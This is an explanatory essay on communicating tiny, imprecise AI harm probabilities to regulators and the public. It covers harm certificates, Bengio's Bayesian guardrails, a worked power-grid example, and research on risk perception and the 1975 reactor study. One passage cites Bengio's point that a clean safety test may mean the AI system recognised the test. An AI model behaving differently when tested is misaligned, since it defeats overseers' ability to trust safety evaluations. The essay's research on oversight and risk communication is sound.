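# Communicating tiny and imprecise probabilities of harm from AI to regulators and the public

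## What is a harm certificate, and what does its number say?

A harm certificate is a statement that the probability of a specified harm from an AI system stays below a stated bound, given a stated world model. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, which engineers use to compute the probability of harm. Some researchers want developers to show, before a powerful AI system goes into use, that its probability of causing serious harm stays below a fixed limit, and a harm certificate would record the result. Such proposals have made AI a newer subject of risk communication, the study of how people state the chance of harm and how others understand it. Much of the evidence in that field comes from medicine, weather, climate and industrial hazards.

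A bound of this kind would be tiny, perhaps a few chances in a million per year, and imprecise, because experts may be unable to agree on one model. The officials who approve the system and the people who live with it will mostly not have built the model. Experiments can test how they interpret the number, but we can judge their answers only if we know what the number means.

### World model, specification and verifier

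*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the idea in detail. The proposal has three parts. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. The safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable and which count as harm. The verifier checks the AI system against the specification inside the world model and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. The certificate may be a proof that the harm never occurs in the world model or, where no such proof exists, an upper bound on the harm's probability.

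The motive for harm certificates comes from older branches of engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Once developers have to supply such figures, society can set a maximum yearly rate for accidents of a given size.

Testing alone gives weaker figures. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. That estimate is optimistic, because a car with a failure rate of exactly one in a million miles would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. Showing from operation alone, with 95% confidence, that a harm has a probability below 3 in a million per year would take about a million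 years of operation without a single case. A certificate for a harm this rare therefore has to rely on a model.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1. A level 9 verifier gives a "sound" bound, meaning that the true probability is no higher than the stated value, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so "true" here means true according to that model.

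Let π be the AI system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and m the world model. The specification ψ assigns them a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which for a harm certificate is the probability that the harm occurs. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permissible range. The certified bound is calculated, but the top of the permissible range is a political choice, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave to collective deliberation. For example, a regulator might tolerate a probability of 10 in a million and receive a certificate with a bound of 3 in a million.

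Critics may object that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty, and that an AI system can execute intricate plans reliably only if the world is regular enough to model. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The argument about intricate plans is the weakest, because a world can be regular enough for a plan to succeed without being regular enough for engineers to tell 1 in a million from 10 in a million. The argument about explicit assumptions holds up better, because regulators can challenge the assumptions if they receive them together with the number.

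### Bounding harm one action at a time

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, also worked on bounding the probability of harm from a single action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating this bound each time an AI system is about to act, and blocking the action if the bound is too high. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes ordinary safety tests as spot checks and says that a clean result may mean only that the testers missed a case that would have revealed a problem, or that the AI system recognised the test.

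The method starts from a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but no one knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the correct member predicts. If the committee uses the highest probability of harm that any member gives, it can never underestimate the danger.

Real theories differ in plausibility, so the method ranks them by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if that probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of the theory itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the theories kept. Bengio and colleagues proved that this bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability. If that initial probability was 1 in 1,000 and the designers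 want 99% assurance, α has to be below 1 in 100,000, so the method keeps some very improbable theories. The proof gives no guarantee if the true theory's initial probability was zero.

One test of the method used a simulated game in which an agent chose among a machine's ten options for up to 25 rounds, and the machine exploded if the reward was too high. Across 10,000 games, a guardrail with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. The cautious setting tended to overestimate the danger of an action. Open problems include how to limit such overestimates and how to compute the probabilities of theories at a realistic scale.

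The programme's later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), bounds a different probability, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, even behind a guardrail. The bound is the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error before training begins, and the factor by which training can increase that share. Neither can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem gives an inequality but no numerical value. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the result in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

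An example in the 2026 paper shows how easily tiny numbers arise. A guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If 1% of predictors make any given error of this kind, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative, and their theorem does not rely on independence. Nearly all of the smallness comes from multiplying the 10,000 error rates together, which is valid only if the errors are independent.

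### Where the proposals stand

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published a harm certificate for a general-purpose AI system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research aims and notes that verifiable models of an AI system's effects "remain challenging to construct".

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs work on the idea with £59m, but has narrowed its plans. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's restated thesis of May 2026, that AI progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verifiable checks became less likely. ARIA cancelled the strand that was to support a general-purpose workflow, dropped a planned call for applications that join software to physical equipment, and now prioritises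 cybersecurity. These changes are weak evidence against the idea itself, since David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the capabilities the programme had meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway.

Narrower bounds do exist. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper limits on the probability that an AI agent breaks a security policy when the components that enforce it, such as a detector of personal data, sometimes fail. These limits hold whatever the correlation between failures. If two detectors each miss 1 leak in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss the same leak 1 time in 10,000. If they always miss the same leaks, the figure is 1 in 100, which is the lowest sound bound without evidence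 about the correlation. The same reasoning applies to a certificate for a deadly harm, though breaking a data policy is far less serious.

### A power grid with three models

Suppose that a company wants to install an AI controller on a regional power grid. ARIA names grid balancing as a possible use of its tools, but Ammann acknowledges that it may not be feasible in practice to directly prove that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. The harm is a deadly blackout, meaning a power cut that the controller causes and in which at least one person dies.

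The company's engineers can describe cables and transformers well. They are less sure how often faults coincide with storms and how quickly human operators step in. Three world models fit the evidence.

| World model | Chance of a deadly blackout per system-year | In powers of ten | As "1 in ..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 in a million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 50 million |
| B | 0.4 in a million | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 2.5 million |
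| C | 3 in a million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 1 in 333,000 |

The notation 10⁻⁶ means one in a million, or 0.0001%. A system-year is one AI system operating for one year, so ten controllers running for one year and one controller running for ten years both make ten system-years. The risk over many system-years has to be calculated separately.

The figures can also be read as expected counts, meaning the average number of events over many repetitions. If model C is right, there are three deadly blackouts per million system-years on average, though any actual million might have none or six. For a single system-year, the expected count almost equals the probability of at least one blackout, because two blackouts in the same year are so improbable. If blackouts occur independently at a rate of 3 in a million per system-year, the two figures differ by about 4.5 in a trillion.

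Together the three models give a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that are all kept because the evidence is not enough to pick one. The formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues allows a world model to return such a set instead of a single distribution. The upper probability of a harm is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, here 3 in a million. The lower probability is the lowest, here 0.02 in a million, which is 150 times smaller. The certificate reports the upper probability as "at most 3 in a million per system-year".

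That figure is an upper bound, not a forecast, so the engineers need not think model C is the most likely of the three. If model A is right, the true figure is far below the bound, but the certificate is still correct.

The figure is an upper probability, not an average across the models. The average is 1.14 in a million with equal weight on each model, but 0.084 in a million with 90% of the weight on A, 9% on B and 1% on C. Other weights can give any value from 0.02 to 3 in a million, and the evidence in this example supplies no weights. The upper probability doesn't need them, which is its main advantage when experts disagree.

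The bound also changes in ways that a measured accident rate would not. If new data rule out model C, the bound falls from 3 to 0.4 in a million, even though the grid and the controller have not changed. If somebody finds a plausible fourth model with a figure of 5 in a million, the bound rises to 5 in a million. Adding a model can never lower the bound, so a team that looks for fewer models may report a lower bound than a more thorough team would. A reader who compares two certificates by their bounds alone could therefore prefer the one from the less thorough team.

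### The parts of the full claim

Written out, the claim is: if at least one of the three world models is adequate, the probability that the controller causes a deadly blackout is at most 3 in a million per system-year. "Adequate" means close enough to reality for its blackout figure to hold. The claim has five parts:

- **Event:** a deadly blackout that the controller causes. Blackouts also kill people on grids without AI, so the wording has to settle whether the figure covers all of them or only those that the controller adds. Ammann suggests measuring harm relative to doing nothing.
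- **Unit of exposure:** one AI system.
- **Period:** one year of operation.
- **Bound:** at most 3 in a million.
- **Condition:** at least one of the three models is adequate.

Press releases, headlines and summaries for ministers will shorten this.

| Shortened version | What it loses | How a reader could take it |
|---|---|---|
| "The chance that the controller causes a deadly blackout is at most 3 in a million per system-year" | Condition | The bound holds however the world works |
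| "The chance that the controller causes a deadly blackout is 3 in a million per system-year" | Condition, "at most" | 3 in a million is the best estimate |
| "At most 3 in a million per system-year" | Condition, event | The figure covers injuries, costly outages and every other harm |
| "At most a 3 in a million chance of a deadly blackout per year" | Condition, unit of exposure | The figure covers all such controllers together |
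| "At most a 3 in a million chance of a deadly blackout" | Condition, unit of exposure, period | The figure covers the controller's whole service life |
| "Certified safe" | All five parts | A deadly blackout cannot happen |

The certificate's own wording is one of the shortened versions, since it leaves out both the event and the condition. Every part except the condition fits into a few familiar words, such as "deadly blackout" or "per year". To understand the condition, though, a reader has to know that the number came from models, that the engineers could not choose between them, and that the certificate gives no bound if all of them are wrong.

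## How do people read "one in a million per year"?

Anyone who reads the power-grid certificate has to decide whether 3 in a million per system-year is a lot or a little. Psychologists and economists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, usually by giving people a small probability and asking what they would pay, what they would choose or how worried they would be. In most of these experiments, people respond weakly to differences between tiny probabilities. The findings are less consistent on why this happens and which wording helps.

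### Differences that readers miss

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant and found that they could not tell safer plants from more dangerous ones without a good deal of extra information. Sunstein (2002) reports some of the figures in *Probability Neglect*. The average premium that people would pay for insurance did not vary across risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. It was also much the same across risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. Each person saw only one of these probabilities.

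The estimates from world models A and C in the grid example differ by a factor of 150. On this evidence, a resident who heard only "0.02 in a million" might react much like a neighbour who heard only "3 in a million".

Kunreuther and colleagues explain the result using psychologist Christopher Hsee's concept of evaluability, which is how easily a reader can tell whether a number is large or small without something to compare it with. Most adults can judge a monthly rent of $5,000 because they know other rents. Few know any other yearly probabilities of death, so 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 both seem small. *["R" you getting this?]*, a 2024 study of how the public understands infection statistics, notes that knowing the average person's risk can help people judge their own.

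Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge the risk of a chemical plant. They compared the plants with other dangers, such as fatal car accidents, and found that readers needed scenarios, placed along the probability scale, that evoked their own feelings of risk.

Seeing two probabilities together also helps, but less than one might hope. Most educated people know that 1 in 100,000 is worse than 1 in a million. Yet in one study Sunstein reviews, people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, although the first cut is three times as large. In another, over 40% of respondents would pay the same amount despite a large change in the risk of death. These answers depend on household budgets as well as views of risk, so they may understate how much of the difference people noticed.

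Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, had 519 Americans play for points that they could exchange for money. Each started with 3,000 to 7,000 points and chose between a riskier option with larger gains and a safer one with smaller gains. For about half of them, the riskier option carried a chance of roughly 1 in 1,000 of losing everything, and the safer one carried no such chance. Slightly more of these people chose the safer option. For the rest, the chance of losing everything was 1 in 10,000 with the safer option and 15 in 10,000 with the riskier one. A clear majority of this group chose the riskier option.

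Choosing the riskier option was sometimes reasonable, because players with fewer than 5,000 points would gain more from it on average. In a second experiment, with 485 people, the probabilities of ruin were ten times higher and the safer option was much better on average for everyone. A smaller majority still chose the riskier option. Perfors and Van Dam conclude that people mostly noticed whether an option carried a danger and ignored its size. The smaller majority suggests that size still made some difference. Losing everything also cost a player at most 70 cents, so the experiments did not test how people respond to catastrophic losses.

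### Zero, or far too much

When tiny probabilities all look alike, many people treat them as zero. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) offered people insurance against rare losses in a laboratory. Sunstein reports that the responses had two peaks. Some people would pay little or nothing, while others would pay far more than the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the amount at stake. Insurance buyers normally pay somewhat more than the expected loss, but these bids were much higher.

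Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found the same split with large sums of money at stake. They gave some probabilities exactly and left others ambiguous. When the probability was ambiguous, fewer people offered nothing and the rest offered more. Increasing the ambiguous probability a thousandfold had almost no effect on the offers, and worry affected them much more than people's own estimates of the probability did. A harm certificate resembles the ambiguous case because the models behind it give different estimates.

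A split like this makes averages misleading. If half the residents near the grid treat 3 in a million as zero and the other half are alarmed, a survey average could look sensible even though hardly anyone holds that view.

Sunstein also cites a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the probability of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Many people seem to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe", and they value a cut in risk from 1% to zero far more than a cut from 4% to 3%. The public may therefore give an engineering team little credit for lowering its bound from 3 to 0.4 in a million, because neither number is zero.

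*Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes a farm-management game in which people could insure against several hazards. Insurance always cost $500 and the expected loss was always $495. Seventy-three percent of players insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would cost them the farm.

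These results fit poorly with prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of choice under risk, which holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) offers a partial explanation. People may overweight a small probability that they read about, but they tend to underweight one that they learn from experience, because most of the time nothing happens. Residents would first read the controller's risk as a number. After ten years without an incident, the same number would probably worry them less, even if the risk had not changed.

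### Probability neglect and its critics

Sunstein argues that strong emotion makes people even less sensitive to probability. They focus on how bad an outcome is and pay too little attention to how likely it is, which he calls "probability neglect." His clearest evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. To avoid the loss, the median person would pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the figures were $7 and $10.

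Sunstein then tested much smaller probabilities. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, and gave half of them a gruesome description of the disease.

| Description of the cancer | Average payment at 1 in a million | Average payment at 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $71 | $194 | $123 (173%) |
| Gruesome | $133 | $241 | $108 (81%) |

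Sunstein interprets the smaller percentage increase in the second row as a sign of probability neglect, but acknowledges that the difference between the rows was not statistically significant. The two increases are nearly the same in dollars. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a tenfold rise in risk only about doubled the payment, but weak evidence that emotion was the cause.

A series of studies by Peter Sandman and colleagues, which Sunstein also reviews, compared responses to nuclear waste, which provoked outrage, with responses to radon, a natural radioactive gas that did not. Where outrage was high, people responded the same way to a risk of 1 in 100,000 as to a risk of 1 in a million. Outrage raised the perceived threat about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in the risk did.

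In *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, Heard and Rakow (2022) showed 85 students graphs of how much a danger multiplied a person's risk. The graphs used identical numbers and differed only in their labels, which were either lung cancer from smoking or car crashes from speeding. The students rated the cancer risk higher, but their cancer ratings rose less as the stated risk rose. The smaller rise could partly be a ceiling effect, since ratings that start high have less room to rise. In a second study with 100 people, the gap between the two labels was larger when people read the risk in a single written statement than when they saw it in a graph.

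People may respond in these ways because they don't believe the number they are given, rather than because they neglect probability. Slovic and colleagues suggested in 1978 that opponents of nuclear power react strongly because they think a catastrophic accident is quite likely. Someone who thinks the true risk is 1 in 100 has no reason to care whether an official says 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Sunstein concedes that in practice it is often hard to tell neglect from a mistaken belief about the probability.

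Others say that the public has a "rival rationality" because people care whether a risk is voluntary, controllable and fairly shared, which experts leave out when they count only expected deaths. Sunstein agrees that such concerns matter but thinks they explain only some of the disagreement. He also grants that an individual with limited time to worry can reasonably ignore a tiny risk, and that focusing on the worst case can be reasonable when nobody knows the probabilities. A risk of 1 in 500,000 that one person may ignore matters more to officials, because it would mean about 400 cases among 200 million people.

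The insensitivity may also be smaller in real markets than when payments are hypothetical, because buyers and workers who do notice small differences in risk can move prices and wages for everyone.

The evidence for this insensitivity is strong, but the evidence that emotion explains it is weaker. A resident who rejects the grid controller despite a bound of 3 in a million may be frightened, may distrust the company, or may object that nobody consulted the town. Researchers could separate these cases by asking people what they think the probability is, as well as how worried they are.

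### The same risk in different formats

The grid controller's bound can take several forms that are mathematically equivalent, apart from rounding.

| Format | Bound per system-year |
|---|---|
| Decimal | 0.000003 |
| Percentage | 0.0003% |
| "1 in X" | about 1 in 333,000 |
| Fixed denominator | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| Count of cases | 3 deadly blackouts per million system-years on average |
| Time between expected events | one deadly blackout per 333,000 years of operation on average |

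A risk probably looks smallest when written as a decimal. In *Frequency or total number?*, Jie (2022) presented the Covid-19 infection rate as a decimal, a frequency or a total number of cases. In a country of 1 billion people, for example, 0.0001, 1 in 10,000 and 100,000 cases all describe the same rate. People perceived the lowest risk when they saw the decimal, and a higher risk when they saw the total than when they saw frequencies with relatively small denominators.

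The usual explanation is denominator neglect, the tendency to look at a fraction's top number and ignore the bottom one. In a classic demonstration, people could win money by drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl with 1 red bean in 10 or one with 9 in 100. They felt more likely to win with the second bowl, although they knew the first gave better odds. Jie found only qualified support for the effect. People seemed to sort denominators into rough groups, such as 1 to 1,000 and 10,000 to 100,000, and equivalent frequencies felt different only when their denominators fell in different groups.

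Several studies of the "1 in X" format found that 1 in 12 feels more likely than 10 in 120, the opposite of what would happen if people mainly looked at the top number. *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) reports five repeats of this comparison, only two of which found a statistically significant effect. Pooling 11 comparisons with 1,131 people gave a clear, small-to-moderate effect of 0.42 standard deviations.

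*"1-in-X" bias* (Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon, 2018) then tested whether "1 in X" makes people less accurate or only more worried. In five experiments, 975 people read about the risk of catching a disease abroad, described as, for example, 1 in 13 or the equivalent 7 in 91. "1 in X" produced higher estimates in all five, but the difference was significant in only two. It was clearest when people answered on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high". Overall, people overestimated the numerical probability more with "1 in X". People with weaker number skills were no more prone to the error than others.

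Sirota and colleagues suggest that denominator neglect appears when people compare two ratios, and the "1 in X" effect when they judge a single ratio. This doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, because Jie also tested denominator neglect by showing different formats to different people.

The "1 in X" effect also appears outside medicine. In *[Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates]* (2024), 76.5% of people who read a figure as "1 in X" judged the increase in immigration to be high or very high, compared with 54.1% of those who read a percentage. Pighin and colleagues (2023) found that "1 in X" could change people's choices between a certain loss and a gamble, but not when one option was clearly better.

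Percentages tend to make a risk look smaller than frequencies do. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) showed people a risk of death as either "12%" or "120 out of 1,000". Readers rated the risk 36 on average when they saw the percentage and 43 when they saw the frequency. A randomly chosen reader of the frequency would rate the risk higher than a randomly chosen reader of the percentage about 60% of the time. Readers also found the percentage slightly easier to understand. Freeman and colleagues recommend using mainly percentages and adding a frequency out of 10,000 for balance.

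This advice may not carry over to a bound of 3 in a million. As a percentage, the bound is 0.0003%, and a reader can easily miscount the zeros. Out of 10,000, it is 0.03 cases, which is hard to picture. The smallest risk that Freeman and colleagues studied was 1 in 10,000, about 33 times higher. Other experiments with low risks have measurement problems. In *[Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects]* (2026), people overestimated stated side-effect risks of 0.1% and 0.01%, but they could answer only in whole percentages, so the smallest answer above zero, 1%, was 10 or 100 times too high.

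The main argument for a fixed denominator is that it makes risks easier to compare. A reader can see at once that 3 in a million is more than 0.4 in a million. When the same risks are written as "1 in 333,000" and "1 in 2.5 million", the larger number stands for the smaller risk. A fixed denominator doesn't help someone who sees only one certificate.

Giving the risk as the time between expected events, such as "one deadly blackout per 333,000 years", could easily suggest that the first blackout is far in the future. If the yearly risk is constant, a blackout is as likely in the first year as in any other. Freeman, Jie and Sirota did not test this format.

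### Do risk ladders help?

Drawings that show each case as one figure in a crowd do not work for tiny risks, because a picture of 3 in a million would need a million figures. A risk ladder instead marks a new risk on a scale among others. On a 10-centimetre linear ladder from zero to 1%, the controller's bound would lie 0.03 millimetres from the bottom, and nobody could tell it from the values for models A and B. On a logarithmic ladder, where each step multiplies the risk by ten, readers could easily tell the three models apart but might not realise how much their risks differ.

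Freeman and colleagues compared the two kinds of ladder for a 12% risk and found no significant difference in perceived risk, worry, understanding or trust. They had also planned to show a 0.1% risk, but did not analyse those results because some participants saw a faulty graphic. The 12% result is therefore weak evidence about a risk of a few in a million, whose position differs far more between the two ladders.

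Sandman's studies tested explanations of nuclear waste and radon that included comparisons with normal risk levels. Sunstein reports that these explanations reduced the effect of outrage from the equivalent of a 4,000-fold increase in risk to about a 2,000-fold increase. That is an improvement, but on a logarithmic scale most of the effect remains. The comparisons worked best when they came from a trusted, neutral source.

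The choice of comparison also matters. Freeman and colleagues found that comparisons with people at different levels of Covid-19 risk helped readers more than comparisons with the chances of other kinds of harm. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, researchers tried several comparisons to explain radioactive substances in food. According to *[Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides]*, only a comparison with cancer risks from radiation and smoking improved objective understanding across all respondents, although others made people feel they understood better. The public may still find a helpful comparison unacceptable.

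### One in a million of what?

A reader who understands the size of a probability can still mistake its reference class, which is the set of cases it refers to, such as days, patients or system-years. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on 3 out of 10 days with conditions like tomorrow's. New York was the only city where a majority chose this answer. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time tomorrow, and the second most common was that it would rain in 30% of the area.

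The same problem arises in medical communication. *[Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes]*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it leaves out the reference class. The guide recommends a sentence such as "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". If the grid controller's risk is given only as "3 in a million", a reader could likewise think it means 3 in a million controllers, customers, hours of operation or blackouts.

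Units also change how serious a risk looks. Slovic and colleagues estimated that about 1 in 3.5 million car trips in the United States ended in a fatal accident, and about 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. For someone who makes 800 trips a year for 50 years, or 40,000 trips, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%.

They gave 79 people, most of them students, either the figures per trip or the figures for 40,000 trips. In the first group, 10% thought the information would change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the second group expected to wear them more. Support for compulsory protection, by seat belt or air bag, was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second.

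The study does not isolate the effect of the unit, because each group also read an argument. The first group read that the risk was too small for seat belts to be necessary, and the second that it was high enough to make them important. The study also measured intentions, and Slovic and colleagues were unsure whether they would last through years of safe driving.

Chaudhry and colleagues offer better evidence that the period matters. In six experiments with real money at stake, more people paid for protection when they were given the chance of at least one loss over a longer period. The effect did not fade when people chose repeatedly and saw the outcomes. People gave less attention to the size of the probability when the period was very long, so there is a limit to how much lengthening the period helps.

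Floods show why people need this calculation done for them. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, and the chance is still 1% the year after one if conditions have not changed. The name wrongly suggests that such floods arrive once a century, and that a town is safe for a long time after one. The chance of at least one is 26% over a 30-year mortgage and 63% over 100 years. Chaudhry and colleagues describe two opposite errors that people make from experience. Some worry most just after a flood and then forget, while others relax after a flood and later feel that the next one is due.

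### A thousand controllers for ten years

The same calculation makes the grid certificate look different. If 1,000 regional grids each use the controller for ten years, that makes 10,000 system-years.

| What the bound covers | Upper limit on the chance of at least one deadly blackout |
|---|---|
| One controller for one day | about 8 in a billion |
| One controller for one year | 3 in a million |
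| One controller for ten years | 30 in a million |
| 1,000 controllers for one year | 0.3% |
| 1,000 controllers for ten years | 3% |

A company could quote the first row and a campaign group the last, and both would be correct. The 3% comes from model C. Model B would give 0.4%, and model A would give 0.02%.

The last row is 10,000 system-years times 3 in a million, or 0.03. This is an upper limit however the failures are related (the union bound). Adding the probabilities of events counts any overlap more than once, so the sum can be too high but never too low.

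If the failures are independent, the exact figure is 1 − (1 − 0.000003)^10,000, or about 2.96%, close to the 3% from simple addition. The gap grows when the events are more common. For disabling injuries over 40,000 car trips, simple addition gives 40%, while Slovic and colleagues calculated 33% by assuming independence.

Now suppose that all 1,000 controllers run the same software and share a flaw. Each year, either all of them cause a deadly blackout or none does, and the chance that they all do is 3 in a million. The chance of at least one blackout in ten years is at most 30 in a million, or 0.003%, far below the 3% limit. But if it happened, there would be a thousand deadly blackouts in one year. The expected number of blackouts over ten years is 0.03 in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at that average could not tell a small chance of one local disaster from a much smaller chance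 of a national one.

A shared flaw can also make the risk estimate for each controller wrong. The 3% limit holds only if each controller's risk stays below 3 in a million per year while the other 999 are running. Engineers might have calculated that figure for one controller whose neighbouring grids used conventional equipment and could send emergency power when something went wrong. If the neighbouring grids run the same software and fail in the same storm, that power may not arrive. If this raised each controller's risk to 9 in a million per year, the limit for all 1,000 over ten years would rise to 9%.

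## Do regulators and experts read such numbers better?

Most of the people in those experiments were students or members of the public who saw a number for a few minutes. Regulators have training, time and staff who can check the calculation. Hardly anyone has tested whether these advantages help them with probabilities of a few in a million. Most of the evidence comes from records of real decisions, in which experts overstated how precisely they knew a tiny probability or disagreed about it by a factor of a thousand.

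### The reactor study of 1975

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, was the first attempt to calculate the overall risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a government adviser who met Rasmussen in 1972 liked the approach but wondered whether they dared attempt it.

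About 50 plants were running, and none had released much radioactivity in an accident, so the team had to calculate the risk instead of measuring it. They drew event trees, which follow an initial fault forward through the success or failure of each safety system. They then drew fault trees, which work backward from a failed system to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause the failure. They combined the failure rates to get a probability for each path to an accident.

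The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors they expected by 1980. They thought most melts would do little harm outside the plant, so their figure for deaths was far lower. The study's Executive Summary compared that figure with those for familiar dangers.

| Cause of death | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
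| Falls | 1 in 10,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

In the summary, the team also compared disasters that would kill 1,000 or more Americans. They expected such an earthquake about once in 50 years and such a reactor accident once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite strike that deadly.

Such comparisons give readers some of the context that Kunreuther and colleagues found they need, but these left out much of the harm. The team noted in a footnote that the reactor figures counted only deaths soon after an accident, and it reported later cancers elsewhere in the summary. For an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor per year, the team estimated 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. At the same probability, their figures imply fewer than ten early deaths. The team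 defended this by saying that nobody had comparable data on the long-term effects of other hazards.

The summary also raised the question of how likely a meltdown would be in 2000 if 1,000 reactors were running. Multiplying the risk per reactor by 1,000 gives 1 in 20 per year. The team called this calculation invalid because later reactors would probably be safer. That objection was reasonable, but the team offered no other figure.

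The press release simplified the results further. According to the summary, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. In the press release, nuclear plants were 10,000 times less likely "to produce fatal accidents", with no mention of large numbers of deaths.

### What the Lewis review found

After Congressman Morris Udall and others complained about the Executive Summary, the commission appointed seven reviewers in 1977, including both critics and defenders of the study, under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the basic method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the study understated its margins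 of error. Rasmussen's team had allowed for an error of a factor of 5 in either direction. The reviewers thought this too small, though they had no better number. The data were thin, and the team had studied only two reactors in detail before extending the results to 98 others.

In one calculation, the result depended heavily on a hidden choice about how to average two estimates. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. This was about 1 in a trillion if rods fail independently, and about 1 in a million if all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does. The team multiplied the two figures and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given roughly 1 in a million, hundreds of times more. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They preferred to give bounds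 when data are this poor, as long as the bounds are narrow enough to be useful.

The grid example has the same problem. The geometric mean of the estimates from models A and C is 0.24 in a million, while their ordinary average is 1.5 in a million. Using the upper probability avoids having to choose between the two averages.

Some readers of WASH-1400 also mistook its medians for means. The true figure is equally likely to be above or below the median. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by probability, and a few very high values can raise it far above the median. Readers who confused the two thought the study predicted fewer failures than it did. The full report was nearly a foot thick, so these were probably not casual readers, but the reviewers don't say how many made the mistake.

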